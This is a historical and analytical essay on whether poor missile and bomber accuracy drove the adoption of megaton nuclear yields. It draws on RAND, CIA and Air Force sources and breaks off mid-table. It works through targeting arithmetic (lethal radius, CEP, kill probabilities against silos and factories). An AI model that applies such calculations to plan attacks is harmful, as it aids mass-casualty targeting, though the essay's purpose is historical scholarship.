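# Did inaccurate delivery cause high-yield nuclear weapons? Yield, accuracy and the shift from one to the other

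## How yield and accuracy combine to destroy a target

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy its explosion releases, measured in kilotons (kt) or megatons (Mt), equivalent to thousands or millions of tons of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 had a yield of about 15 kt. In 1963, Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* counted about 1,600 bombs of 24 Mt ready for American B-52 bombers, each more than a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By then the Soviet Union had tested a device of about 50 Mt. Yields later fell, and most warheads on American long-range missiles now have yields of about 100 to 455 kt. These missiles usually land within a couple of hundred metres of their aim points, whereas the first ones missed by a kilometre or more.

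Many accounts link these two changes. The Strategist's *Getting from megatons to kilotons*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, makes the typical argument that early intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, launched from land) were so inaccurate that they carried warheads of a megaton or more to destroy targets even when they missed by a mile, and that better guidance then allowed smaller warheads. This is the compensation view, the claim that governments sought high yields to make up for inaccurate delivery. Part of it rests on sound arithmetic, but that arithmetic works very differently for a missile silo and for a city.

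### From yield to lethal radius

A nuclear explosion low in the atmosphere wrecks buildings mainly through blast, a wave of compressed air. Engineers measure the wave by its overpressure, the excess over normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). Overpressure falls with distance, and each structure fails above a certain level. The lethal radius is the distance from the explosion within which a weapon destroys a given kind of target.

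That distance depends heavily on the target. A hard target, such as a missile silo or a command bunker, is built to withstand blast. Cities, airfields and other targets without such protection are called soft. A background paper that the White House adviser Kaysen passed on to President Kennedy in May 1963 took 6 psi as the level for severe damage to an industrial city and 300 or 3,500 psi as the level for hard targets (Kaysen 1963, *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy*). Hardness is separate from military importance. Many targets of counterforce attacks, which are attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, are soft. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 1985) lists air bases, naval bases and radars among them.

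Lethal radius grows much more slowly than yield. Blast spreads in every direction, so to bring the same overpressure to twice the distance, an explosion must fill a sphere with eight times the volume, which takes eight times the energy. The 1977 edition of the US government's handbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, states that the distance to which a given overpressure extends increases as the cube root of the yield, provided that the height of the explosion increases in proportion to that distance. A thousandfold rise in yield therefore gives a tenfold rise in radius. The handbook's chapter on blast, *Air Blast Phenomena in Air and Surface Bursts*, gives curves only for a 1-kt explosion, which the reader must scale up, and warns that real ground can produce significant deviations.

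Official American figures from the time closely follow the cube-root rule. On 30 July 1963, during debate over a ban on most nuclear testing, the director of central intelligence briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, on how Soviet and American weapons compared. The CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) charts the greatest distance at which an explosion would severely damage the silo of a Minuteman, the new American ICBM. The CIA rated the silo at 300 psi. The distances are 0.43 miles for 1.2 Mt, 0.85 miles for 9 Mt and 1.9 miles for 100 Mt. From the smallest weapon to the largest, yield rises about 83 times and distance about 4.4 times, which is close to the cube root of 83. A 100-Mt weapon would have had to land within two miles of a silo to be sure of severely damaging it.

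### From lethal radius to kill probability

The circular error probable (CEP) measures accuracy. It is the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. The kill probability, the chance that a single working weapon destroys its target, depends on the ratio of lethal radius to CEP.

Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text for students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, derives it from an assumption about misses. Each miss is the sum of many small, more or less independent errors, so the weapons scatter around the aim point in the bell-shaped normal distribution, equally in all directions. The chance that a weapon lands farther out than some distance R then shrinks exponentially with the square of R. At a distance of one CEP that chance is one half, by the definition of CEP. At any other distance it must be one half raised to the power (R/CEP)². If R is the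 lethal radius, a weapon that lands farther out than R fails and one that lands closer succeeds, which gives

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where P is the kill probability. A weapon whose lethal radius equals its CEP has an even chance. Double the lethal radius and the chance is 0.94; halve it and the chance is 0.16.

The CIA's chart supplies R but no CEP. One mile is a reasonable figure for the first generation of missiles, since The Strategist gives 1.8 km for the Atlas, an early American ICBM. (The chart has the distances in "mi." without specifying nautical or statute miles, which makes no difference so long as the CEP is in the same unit.) Putting the three distances into the formula, and then repeating the sum for better accuracy, gives these kill probabilities against a 300-psi silo:

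| CEP | 1.2 Mt | 9 Mt | 100 Mt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| ½ mile | 0.40 | 0.87 | above 0.99 |
| ¼ mile | 0.87 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

At a CEP of one mile, the 1.2-Mt warhead has a 0.12 chance of destroying the target. Halving the CEP raises that chance to 0.40. Getting the same improvement from yield alone would take a warhead eight times as large, 9.6 Mt. The CIA drew the same conclusion in *Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), which states on the fourth page of the original typescript that "greater gains accrue from improving accuracy than from increasing warhead yields."

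The chance of destroying a target depends on the ratio of lethal radius to CEP. Lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield, so dividing CEP by some factor is worth multiplying yield by the cube of that factor. According to Time, Pentagon officials in August 1963 used the rule of thumb that a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy was equivalent to doubling the yield, which is almost exactly what the cube root gives. Analysts often rate a weapon against hard targets by yield to the power 2/3 divided by CEP squared. On that measure, as Washburn points out, halving CEP multiplies the rating by four, whereas doubling the yield multiplies it by 1.6. Leitenberg mistakenly says that halving CEP multiplies the rating by eight, but an eightfold increase in yield is what would produce the same fourfold gain.

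The formula can also be solved for the yield that a planner needs for a chosen kill probability. A 90 per cent chance of destroying the 300-psi silo requires about 91 Mt at a CEP of one mile, about 11 Mt at half a mile, 1.4 Mt at a quarter of a mile, and roughly 90 kt at a tenth of a mile. The required yield changes a thousandfold over a range of accuracy that missiles really did cover, which gives the compensation view a strong physical basis.

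An attacker can also make up for wide misses by sending more weapons. If their misses are independent, five 9-Mt warheads with a CEP of one mile together have the same 0.92 chance of destroying the target as a single 100-Mt warhead, with less than half the megatons. In *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, written four weeks before the briefing, McCone (1963) doubted that the very largest Soviet warheads would be useful against hardened American missile sites. He expected the Soviets to use their several hundred ICBMs with warheads of about 10 Mt instead.

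An attacker can also need more yield because the defender has hardened its targets, even if accuracy stays the same. Washburn gives an approximate formula for kill probability that includes hardness. For a 300-psi target and a CEP of one nautical mile, it gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.36 and 0.89 for the three warheads, close to the results from the CIA's distances. By the same formula, rebuilding a silo to withstand 2,000 psi instead of 300 halves the attacker's lethal radius, which cancels the effect of an eightfold rise in yield. For a later and far more accurate Minuteman warhead, Leitenberg gives a kill probability of 96.8 per cent against a 300-psi silo, 59 per cent at 2,000 psi and 26 per cent at 10,000 psi.

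These probabilities are idealised, mostly in the attacker's favour. The formula treats the lethal radius as a sharp edge, though the chance of destruction tapers off with distance. It covers only weapons that work, so an attacker must multiply by reliability, which the CIA named beside accuracy as a way to get more out of existing missiles. It also assumes that the misses are centred on the target. An error that shifts all the shots together, such as a mistake in the target's position on the map, can land them in a tight group in the wrong place, and sending more of them then helps much less. The lethal radii were also uncertain. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs that planners on both sides had to extrapolate the effects of multimegaton explosions on silos and would overbuild to be safe. None of this changes the trade-off between yield and CEP, which depends only on the lethal radius growing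 with the cube root of yield.

### Why the trade hardly matters against a city

A 1-Mt explosion in the air produces more than 5 psi four miles away, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. If that distance is the lethal radius against a soft target, a warhead with a CEP of one mile has a kill probability above 0.9999, and halving the CEP raises it by less than 0.0001. The warhead that fails seven times in eight against a silo is practically certain to destroy an airfield. Against a large city, even the idea of a miss loses some of its meaning, since a weapon that lands a mile off target moves the circle of destruction from one set of districts to another.

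Against a city, more yield still helps an attacker by enlarging the area destroyed. That area grows as the 2/3 power of yield, so analysts add up arsenals in "equivalent megatons" when cities are the target. This reason for wanting yield would hold even with perfect aim. The 2/3 rule also favours several moderate weapons over one giant one, since ten 10-Mt warheads cover more than twice the area of one 100-Mt warhead. Time reported that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the Senate in August 1963 that dividing an attack among several smaller weapons would achieve greater destruction and also saturate any defences.

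Higher yield does compensate for poor accuracy, even against soft targets, when misses run to several miles. The Soviet R-7, the first ICBM, had a CEP of 5 km, a little over three miles, according to The Strategist. Against an airfield, with the same 5-psi criterion, a 20-kt warhead on such a missile would have had a kill probability of about 0.08. A 1-Mt warhead would have had 0.68, and an 8-Mt warhead, the yield American analysts listed for the missile in December 1962, would have had 0.99. The compensation view can therefore be right about very inaccurate missiles aimed at almost anything and moderately inaccurate missiles aimed at silos, but it does little to explain a high yield on a missile with a one-mile CEP aimed at a city. Any claim that poor accuracy made megaton yields necessary needs to specify a date and a target.

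### Three questions about cause

The arithmetic shows that high yield can make up for poor aim, but not that governments built high-yield weapons for that reason. Historical evidence is needed on three questions: why people invented such weapons, why governments bought them in large numbers, and why yields later fell. All three could have the same cause, but evidence about one does not answer the others.

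For each weapon, it helps to ask whether it would have been built even if delivery had been accurate from the start. If so, inaccuracy did not cause it, however useful the extra yield later proved. This test fails when two reasons would each have been enough, because removing either one changes nothing and the test wrongly rules out both. It works better when it also covers whether yields would have been as high or the weapons as numerous.

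The hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb made multimegaton yields practical, and the United States first tested one at full scale in 1952. Inaccurate delivery caused its invention only if it influenced the scientists and officials who pressed for the bomb, and if accurate delivery would have led them to drop or delay the project. The evidence has to come from before the decision, because a later remark that the bomb suited inaccurate missiles doesn't show why anyone set out to build it.

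The best evidence that inaccuracy led to the purchase of high-yield weapons would be requirements that set a warhead's minimum yield according to the missile's expected CEP. If inaccuracy was the cause, the least accurate carriers of any given year should also have had the largest warheads. Time's inventory for 1963 does not fit that pattern well. The 24-Mt bombs were for aircraft, whose crews could fly to the target, while the Polaris, a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) and hardly the most accurate carrier of its day, had an 800-kt warhead. This counts against a simple version of the compensation view but does not refute it, because the weight a missile can lift also limits its warhead.

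Better accuracy alone does not explain why yields fell. In the formula, it makes a smaller warhead sufficient but not preferable. A planner whose missiles become more accurate can keep the old yield and have a higher kill probability, or target harder silos. For yields to fall, somebody must also have wanted smaller warheads, perhaps to fit more of them on one missile or to do less damage around the target. If accuracy made the fall possible, yields should drop after accuracy improves, and on the weapons whose accuracy improved. An earlier drop, or a drop on other weapons, would need another explanation.

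There are three competing answers to these questions. The compensation view is that inaccuracy came first, and high yields were adopted to make up for it. The second view is that the hydrogen bomb came first, for other reasons, and its yield then made it worthwhile to build missiles that would otherwise have been too inaccurate. The third is that targets, air defences and the politics of the arms race determined the yield. The paper that Kaysen sent to Kennedy reads like an argument for the third view. It records the Joint Chiefs' case for bombs of 50 to 100 Mt, which was that Soviet targets were becoming more numerous and more hardened, that very large weapons would help against targets whose position was uncertain, and that the bombs would bring psychological and political advantages.

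## The view that high yields made up for poor aim

The compensation view rests on wartime experience as well as on calculations about missiles and silos. During the Second World War, British and American airmen learned how far bombs fell from their targets in combat, and the analysts who first worked out what megaton bombs would be useful for had that experience in mind.

### How badly wartime bombers aimed

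Before the war the Royal Air Force had designed Bomber Command for precise attacks on important industrial plants. German fighters made daylight raids too costly, so the crews flew at night, and their commanders had to keep lowering their estimates of how well the crews could aim. A plan of January 1941 for attacking Germany's synthetic oil plants assumed an aiming error of no more than 300 yards on moonlit nights. The Air Staff already had photographs showing no major damage to two such plants at Gelsenkirchen, which nearly 300 aircraft had supposedly bombed. By April the staff estimated the error at nearer 1,000 yards, or 600 in the best conditions.

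Even that was far too hopeful. In August 1941 a War Cabinet official named Butt compared more than 600 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July with their crews' reports. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets, only a third had come within five miles. The proportion was two-thirds over the French ports and a tenth over the heavily defended Ruhr. At full moon it was two-fifths, and without a moon a fifteenth. Counting every aircraft that set out lowered all these proportions by a third. Bomber Command's officers objected that the weather had been bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties, but later research found that about half of the command's bombs in the year to May 1941 had fallen in open country.

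If the misses were normally distributed, a third of aircraft within five miles would mean a CEP of about six and a half miles, twice that of the R-7 missile. The comparison is rough because many crews had lost their way, and their misses would not fit that pattern around the aim point.

The Air Staff responded by choosing larger targets. Its plan of September 1941 called for 4,000 heavy bombers to destroy 43 German towns with a total population of about 15 million, and it assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft would reach the target. Lord Trenchard, a former head of the air force, had argued for this approach in May. He said that bombs that missed a ship fell in the sea, whereas nearly every bomb aimed at a target in a German city would do some damage to German morale. The compensation view describes the same trade, except that the Air Staff made up for poor aim with a larger target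 instead of a larger explosion.

American airmen entered the war expecting to do much better by daylight. For an attack on a German power station, *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of the American air plan of 1942, assumed an average error of 1,000 feet from 20,000 feet. In combat, only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). If the misses were normally distributed, that corresponds to a CEP of about 1,800 feet. The surveyors blamed cloud, smoke, anti-aircraft fire, hurried training and the tight formations that crews flew for protection against fighters. The Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) describes the early raids on Japan from bases in China as "of insufficient weight and accuracy to produce significant results."

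The British had reasons besides poor aim for bombing cities. Charles Portal, who led Bomber Command in 1940 and then the whole air force, already favoured attacks on German towns before Butt counted the misses, and the chiefs of staff thought civilian morale was Germany's weakest point. Better aim did not end the practice either. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey recorded that new navigational techniques allowed the Royal Air Force to return to industrial targets with part of its force in the second half of 1944, with notable success. Yet the tonnage dropped on German cities rose greatly from that autumn.

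### RAND's calculations for megaton bombs

The clearest link between this experience and megaton yields is *Implications of Large-Yield Nuclear Weapons* (1952), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force. Late in 1951 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had told RAND that bombs of 1 to 25 Mt might be available within a few years. The strategist Bernard Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch and the physicist Ernst Plesset studied what such bombs would do and briefed officials on the results. According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), they eventually briefed President Truman as well. The three finished the report in July 1952, a few months before the first full-scale thermonuclear test.

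The detailed calculations are in a companion memorandum by Hitch and Capron (1952), in *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*. They took a CEP of 3,000 feet as good bombing, 5,500 feet as average and 8,000 feet as poor. Their targets were mainly industrial. They counted a target as soft if 20 psi would destroy it, as with an oil refinery or an aircraft factory, and as hard if it took 50 psi, as with some steel works and power stations. Both levels lie well above the 5 or 6 psi that wrecks ordinary city buildings and well below the 300 psi of an early Minuteman silo. The chances that a single bomb would destroy its target were:

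| CEP | Target | 20 kt | 150 kt | 1 Mt | 5 Mt | 25 Mt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ft | soft | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 ft | hard | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5,500 ft | soft | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5,500 ft | hard | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 8,000 ft | soft | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 8,000 ft | hard | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

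A shorter table in the main report rounds the same figures. A 150-kt bomb has a 0.6 chance against a soft target with good aim and 0.13 with poor aim, while a 25-Mt bomb has a 1.0 chance either way. Against a hard target, poor aim lowers the 150-kt bomb's chance from 0.3 to 0.05, the 5-Mt bomb's from 1.0 to 0.5, and the 25-Mt bomb's only from 1.0 to 0.8.

(Online transcriptions of both documents contain slips. One row of the shorter table reads "3MT", although the text beside it and the longer table both have 5 Mt. The longer table's last CEP reads 6,000 feet where the text has 8,000, and its entry for 150 kt against a hard target with good aim reads 0.52. The shorter table has 0.3 there, and the kill-probability formula, fitted to the neighbouring entries, gives the 0.32 used above.)

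Hitch and Capron concluded that with a 25-Mt bomb, CEP "becomes inconsequential". They estimated that destroying a hard target for certain with poor aim would take about eighteen 150-kt bombs, which understated their case. If each bomb had an independent 0.05 chance of destroying the target, eighteen would have only a 0.60 chance between them, and a 0.9 chance would take 45. A single 25-Mt bomb had a 0.83 chance. According to RAND, a hydrogen bomb would use only about twice as much scarce material as the standard atomic bomb. Using fewer bombs also meant that aircraft had fewer to carry through Soviet defences.

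By the same figures, if bombers had achieved the 1,000-foot error that American planners assumed in 1942, a 150-kt bomb would have had a 0.97 chance against a hard industrial target and would almost never have failed against a soft one. Better aim would therefore have removed most of the need for megaton yields against the factories on the target list. This is probably the best argument for the compensation view, because it rests on the targets and bombs that American analysts were considering at the time.

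Hitch and Capron also explained why they did not count on better aim. They thought existing atomic bombs could cripple the Soviet economy if enough aircraft got through, but they described doubts about this as widespread and "not entirely unreasonable". A 25-Mt bomb removed two of these doubts: whether planners were underestimating how much accuracy would suffer in combat, as many had in the Second World War, and whether the targets were tougher than planners believed.

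High yield made up for poor intelligence too. A bomb with so large a lethal radius would often need no reconnaissance flight beforehand, and there would be less need for one afterwards to check the damage. Hitch and Capron calculated that, against cities, a CEP of 6,200 feet would reduce deaths from 25-Mt bombs by about 5 per cent and deaths from 5-Mt bombs by 8 to 10 per cent, so planners could safely ignore the inaccuracy. RAND reached a similar result for an attack on a Soviet army group in the field. Three 25-Mt bombs would kill or injure 100,000 soldiers with good intelligence and 75,000 with less accurate delivery. Matching that might take between 50 and 300 bombs of 40 kt, depending on intelligence and aim.

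By the same reasoning, megaton bombs were most useful to the side that was worse at delivering bombs. The Soviet Union had no experience of long-range strategic bombing and no bases near the United States. RAND warned that with 50 hydrogen bombs and "little skill in selecting targets or in hitting them", the Soviet Union could stop American industry from mobilising for years. The warning shows that American analysts in 1952 understood yield as a substitute for skill, but it is not evidence of why Soviet leaders wanted the bomb.

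### The first intercontinental missiles

Current statements of the view, such as an article in The Strategist, usually start with missiles. The article discusses Andrew Davies's earlier proposal to ban thermonuclear weapons and limit yields to the kiloton range, on the grounds that modern delivery systems can achieve the same effects with smaller warheads.

The article's CEPs of 1.8 km for Atlas and 5 km for the R-7 are about 5,900 and 16,400 feet. Atlas was therefore about as accurate as the average bomber in the 1952 calculations, and the R-7 about half as accurate as the poor one. With the lethal radii implied by the table above, a 1-Mt warhead on Atlas would have had a 0.60 chance of destroying a soft factory and a 0.32 chance of destroying a hard one. With a 150-kt warhead, the chances would have been 0.23 and 0.09. On the R-7, the chance of destroying a soft factory would have been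 0.03 at 150 kt, 0.11 at 1 Mt and 0.38 at 8 Mt.

These missiles needed high yields to be of much use against anything smaller than a city, and even an 8 Mt warhead did not make the R-7 reliable against a factory. The figures do not show, however, whether the inaccurate missile or the large warhead came first.

### Inventing the bomb and buying it

The RAND team did not think poor aim made the hydrogen bomb essential for the United States. RAND judged that "not very much is gained" by using one against a soft target with good aim. A second 150-kt bomb would raise the chance of success from 0.63 to 0.86, and a third to 0.95. The new weapon was "primarily insurance" for the United States, and Hitch and Capron called it a luxury. Yet the main report closes by warning that the country might lose its ability to deter the Soviet Union, and even its chance of survival, unless it developed thermonuclear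 weapons as fast as possible. That urgency came from the prospect of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, which would have endangered even an American bomber force with perfect aim.

The study's 1952 calculation also came too late to have caused Truman's decision to develop the weapon, which he made in January 1950, and RAND began work only after Los Alamos had told it what yields to expect. Compensating for poor aim did not require a hydrogen bomb either. According to RAND, the United States could already have had ordinary fission bombs of 500 kt and could probably build one of 1 Mt by fairly straightforward methods. Against a soft target with average aim, that 1-Mt bomb would have had a 0.65 chance of success, compared with 0.26 for a 150-kt bomb.

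A defender of the compensation view can reply that the view should explain the arsenal, not the invention. The device that the United States tested in 1952 was an experiment, and the megatons in the arsenal came from years of later orders. In March 1952 the RAND team briefed the Air Staff, the defense secretary's office, Strategic Air Command (the American nuclear bomber force) and then the agencies responsible for atomic development. These officials would decide how many bombs to request and how large they should be. If the argument about CEP led them to order more or larger bombs, then poor aim helped build up the stockpile even though it had nothing to do with the invention.

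This reply is correct but incomplete, and there is some evidence that the buyers did reason this way. The contents page of Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) lists CEP among the planning factors, ahead of the sections on choosing weapons and on how much damage each target required. Accuracy therefore helped determine which weapons the command needed. But so did the hardness of the targets, and hard targets call for high yield even when aim is good. In Hitch and Capron's table, at the best CEP, moving from 150 kt to 5 Mt raises the chance of destroying a hard target from 0.32 to 0.99.

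The weapons the services sought fit this view less well. Burr reports a speech in which Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, expressed great confidence that his B-47 and B-52 crews could deliver their weapons accurately. Yet the Air Force wanted its largest bombs for these aircraft. Late in 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann told an official advisory committee that Strategic Air Command was confident it could deliver weapons with its large planes and wanted the largest possible explosion. He may have meant that the bombers would get through to their targets, rather than that the bombs would land accurately, but in either case he did not present the demand for yield as a remedy for bad aim.

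Very high yields could make aim worse. RAND calculated that a B-47 or a prototype B-52 might only just escape the heat of its own 25-Mt bomb, and that making the bomb take 50 or 60 seconds longer to fall would almost certainly solve the problem. In a steady 50-knot wind, a bomb that falls for an extra minute drifts about 5,000 feet farther, and the crew has to predict that drift correctly.

LeMay did expect the first ICBMs to be inaccurate. According to Burr, he therefore gave them the easier job of damaging Soviet air bases and defences at the start of a war and suppressing them until bombers arrived to destroy them.

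The Navy's plans for what became its Polaris missile conflict most directly with the compensation view. According to Burr, a study that the chief of naval operations, Arleigh Burke, endorsed in the late 1950s proposed a first version with a yield of 0.4 Mt and a CEP of four miles. It would have been less accurate than the R-7 and carried a much smaller warhead, the opposite of what the view predicts. The warhead had to be light enough for a submarine's missile, about 600 pounds in the design that Burke had approved some months earlier, and this limit probably did more than the CEP to determine the yield. The Navy dealt with the inaccuracy by choosing targets that were hard to miss, such as Moscow and other heavily defended centres of population or industry. If a blast pressure of 5 psi destroys a building, the proposed warhead would have had about a 0.31 chance of destroying any particular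 building at the aim point, compared with about 0.05 for a 20-kt warhead on the same missile.

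## The view that the hydrogen bomb came first and made inaccurate missiles acceptable

The main rival to the compensation view holds that the hydrogen bomb came before the decision to build inaccurate missiles. Its evidence comes from the arguments people made over the bomb in 1949 and from the Air Force's changes to the specification of Atlas, its first ICBM, between 1951 and 1954.

### The decision to develop the bomb

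The physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller discussed the idea of a hydrogen bomb over lunch early in 1942, according to Galison and Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989), a history of scientists' part in the decision to build it. Physicists then expected the fission bomb to be so simple that they could spend most of their effort on the hydrogen bomb. They understood from the start that its force would depend only on how much fuel it held, and that the fuel would cost cents per gram, against hundreds of dollars for fission explosive. Teller led the theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos from the autumn of 1943. By February 1944 the laboratory doubted that it could get the fuel hot enough, and it gave the project a low priority for the rest of the war.

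Officials were discussing very large yields before the first atomic test. In December 1944 a government committee on postwar policy wrote that hydrogen bombs might be ten thousand times as powerful as fission bombs, and that an enemy could perhaps decide a war with them in the day before declaring it. In May 1945, six weeks before the test, the director of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave officials a figure of 10 to 100 Mt. These estimates were based on what the physics seemed to allow and did not depend on any theory of bombing errors.

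The project stayed modest until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Teller, the physicist Ernest Lawrence, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American weapons programme, then pressed for a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. The physicist Herbert York set out both sides' arguments in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the government declassified the main report in 1974. The advocates held that the Soviet Union would succeed sooner or later, and that an America without the bomb would then be a second-class power at best and at worst would have surrendered. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other.

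The commission referred the question to its General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, and asked whether the country would use such a weapon and how its military value would compare with that of fission bombs. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and heard from General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others. It estimated a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years but advised against trying.

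Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the only reason to have the bomb was to "devastate a vast area with a single bomb", which meant slaughtering civilians, and that it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and I. I. Rabi went further, calling the weapon evil in any light and proposing that other nations join a pledge not to develop it. Both groups answered the Soviet argument by saying that the large American stock of fission bombs would be enough to retaliate if Moscow used a hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them and announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead.

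None of the reasons that York reports from either side is poor aim. Delivery comes up only because the committee mentioned the need to deliver the bomb as the one limit on its power. When the committee tried to compare costs, it used the area of damage per dollar and could not tell whether the new bomb would be cheaper than fission bombs. That measure is sensible for a weapon meant for cities, where aim hardly matters.

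A scientific committee's views are weak evidence of what officers wanted. A bomber commander may well have welcomed a wider margin for error, and by 1952 RAND was making that argument. But the advocates mainly feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and better American aim would not have eased that fear. In York's reconstruction of what would have happened without Truman's decision, Soviet progress also restarts the American project, regardless of bombing accuracy. He supposes that the partly thermonuclear Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off a large American programme, which would have reached a multimegaton design between September 1955 and April 1956.

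### What the Air Force first asked of Atlas

The Air Force had no ICBM under development in January 1950, when Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. It had cancelled its one ballistic missile project of that range in the late 1940s and was developing two pilotless aircraft, Snark and Navaho, instead. In January 1951, after RAND reported that engines and guidance had advanced far enough, it gave the aircraft manufacturer Convair a study contract for what became Atlas. According to Neufeld (1990), writing for the Office of Air Force History, the specification was for an 8,000-pound atomic warhead, a range of 5,000 nautical miles and a CEP of 1,500 feet.

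The specification for Atlas required far greater accuracy for its range than earlier weapons had achieved, allowing an error of only one part in 20,000. The German V-2 rocket had missed by ten miles over a range of 200, or one part in 20, according to *USAF's Ballistic Missiles* (Schwiebert, 1964), an Air Force historian's account of the programme. American daylight bombers over Germany had achieved a CEP of about 1,800 feet, but from only a few miles up.

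Weight was as serious a problem as accuracy, because a heavier warhead needed a bigger rocket. *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) describes the design that Convair had reached by 1952 as a missile 160 feet high with five engines, able to carry a 4,500-pound bomb. A version with seven engines would have carried 7,000 pounds. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the programme, told Congress that an ICBM designed in 1951 would have weighed about a million pounds. The Atlas that flew weighed a quarter of that and had three engines.

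American analysts also judged Soviet missiles by the weight of the warhead they could carry. Schwiebert reports that specialists at a briefing in August 1952 thought the Soviet Union might be able to land a 2,000-pound warhead on the north-western United States by 1956, and an 8,000-pound warhead anywhere in the country by 1958 if it gave the work top priority. A Los Alamos scientist recalled that the question missile engineers asked most often in those years was when the laboratory would have a warhead light enough to make missiles practical.

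### How the requirement came down

The first relaxation of the Atlas missile's accuracy requirement came two months after the first full-scale hydrogen explosion. The device that the United States set off on 1 November 1952 yielded 10.4 Mt, but at 82 tons it was too heavy for any aircraft or missile to carry. Still, the test proved the principle, and weapon designers were already working on lighter versions. On 30 December a committee under the aeronautical engineer Clark Millikan advised the Air Force to widen the permitted error for Atlas from 1,500 feet to one mile and to cut the payload to 3,000 pounds. Gainor quotes the committee's reason, "anticipated developments in atomic warheads", which he takes as a guarded reference to the hydrogen bomb.

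In March 1953 Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that a 1 Mt bomb could weigh less than a ton by 1960. Schriever, then a colonel, was in the audience on other business. He went to Princeton in May to hear von Neumann confirm it, and twelve days later Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's special assistant for research, made the same trip.

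Gardner was already asking why the Atlas specification was so strict. The Air Research and Development Command, which was responsible for the missile, replied that some "silly operational requirements" had crept into the Atlas and Navaho programmes and that recent advances allowed it to relax them. Schwiebert, who reports the exchange, does not say who had originally supported the requirements.

In the autumn Gardner set up the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, better known by its code name, Teapot, with von Neumann as chairman. The committee reported on 10 February 1954 that an ICBM might need to carry only 1,500 pounds, and that the Air Force could relax the required accuracy to "at least two, and probably three, nautical miles". It said the missile could be ready in six to eight years under new management. Two days earlier RAND had issued a report by the physicist Bruno Augenstein.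 He also proposed cutting the warhead to 1,500 pounds, which he thought would make the missile 40 per cent smaller, and he expected a useful system before 1960, five years sooner than the existing plan.

On 1 March 1954 a test in the Pacific showed that a much lighter hydrogen bomb worked. On 16 March the Air Council, a panel of senior Air Force generals, recommended revising the service's requirements for CEP and payload to reflect the latest projected "warhead weights and yields". Three days later the Air Force secretary ordered the programme to go ahead.

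In these documents, the planners started from the yield that the weapon laboratories expected to offer and worked out how much inaccuracy they could now accept, rather than setting a yield to suit the CEP they expected.

### How much of the loosening the yield explains

The cube-root rule provides a check on whether the new warhead justified the looser accuracy requirement. Increasing the CEP from 1,500 feet to 2 nautical miles multiplies it by 8.1, which takes about 530 times the yield to offset. Increasing it to 3 nautical miles multiplies it by 12.2, which takes about 1,800 times the yield.

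Warhead yield did not increase by nearly that much. Gainor describes 1 Mt as fifty times the power of the fission warhead that the Air Force first planned for Atlas, which implies a yield of about 20 kt for that warhead. Multiplying 20 kt by 530 gives nearly 11 Mt, and by 1,800 gives 36 Mt, yields that no one was proposing for a missile.

A fiftyfold rise in yield justifies multiplying the CEP by 3.7, to about 5,500 feet, which is close to the one mile that Millikan's committee had suggested in December 1952. The Teapot Committee's figure is 2.2 to 3.3 times as large as that, so something other than yield must account for the difference. Yield would explain a smaller share of the increase if the original warhead had been more powerful. A change from 150 kt, the largest fission bomb in RAND's 1952 table, to 1 Mt would justify a CEP of only about 2,800 feet.

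Kill probabilities for a target at the aim point make the missing part clearer. The 5-psi column uses the four-mile radius for a 1-Mt air burst, and the two factory columns use lethal radii derived from RAND's 1952 figures.

| Warhead | CEP | City building (5 psi) | Soft factory (20 psi) | Hard factory (50 psi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kt | 1,500 ft | above 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1 Mt | 5,500 ft | above 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
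| 1 Mt | 2 nautical miles | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 1 Mt | 3 nautical miles | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 500 kt | 2 nautical miles | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 20 kt | 2 nautical miles | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

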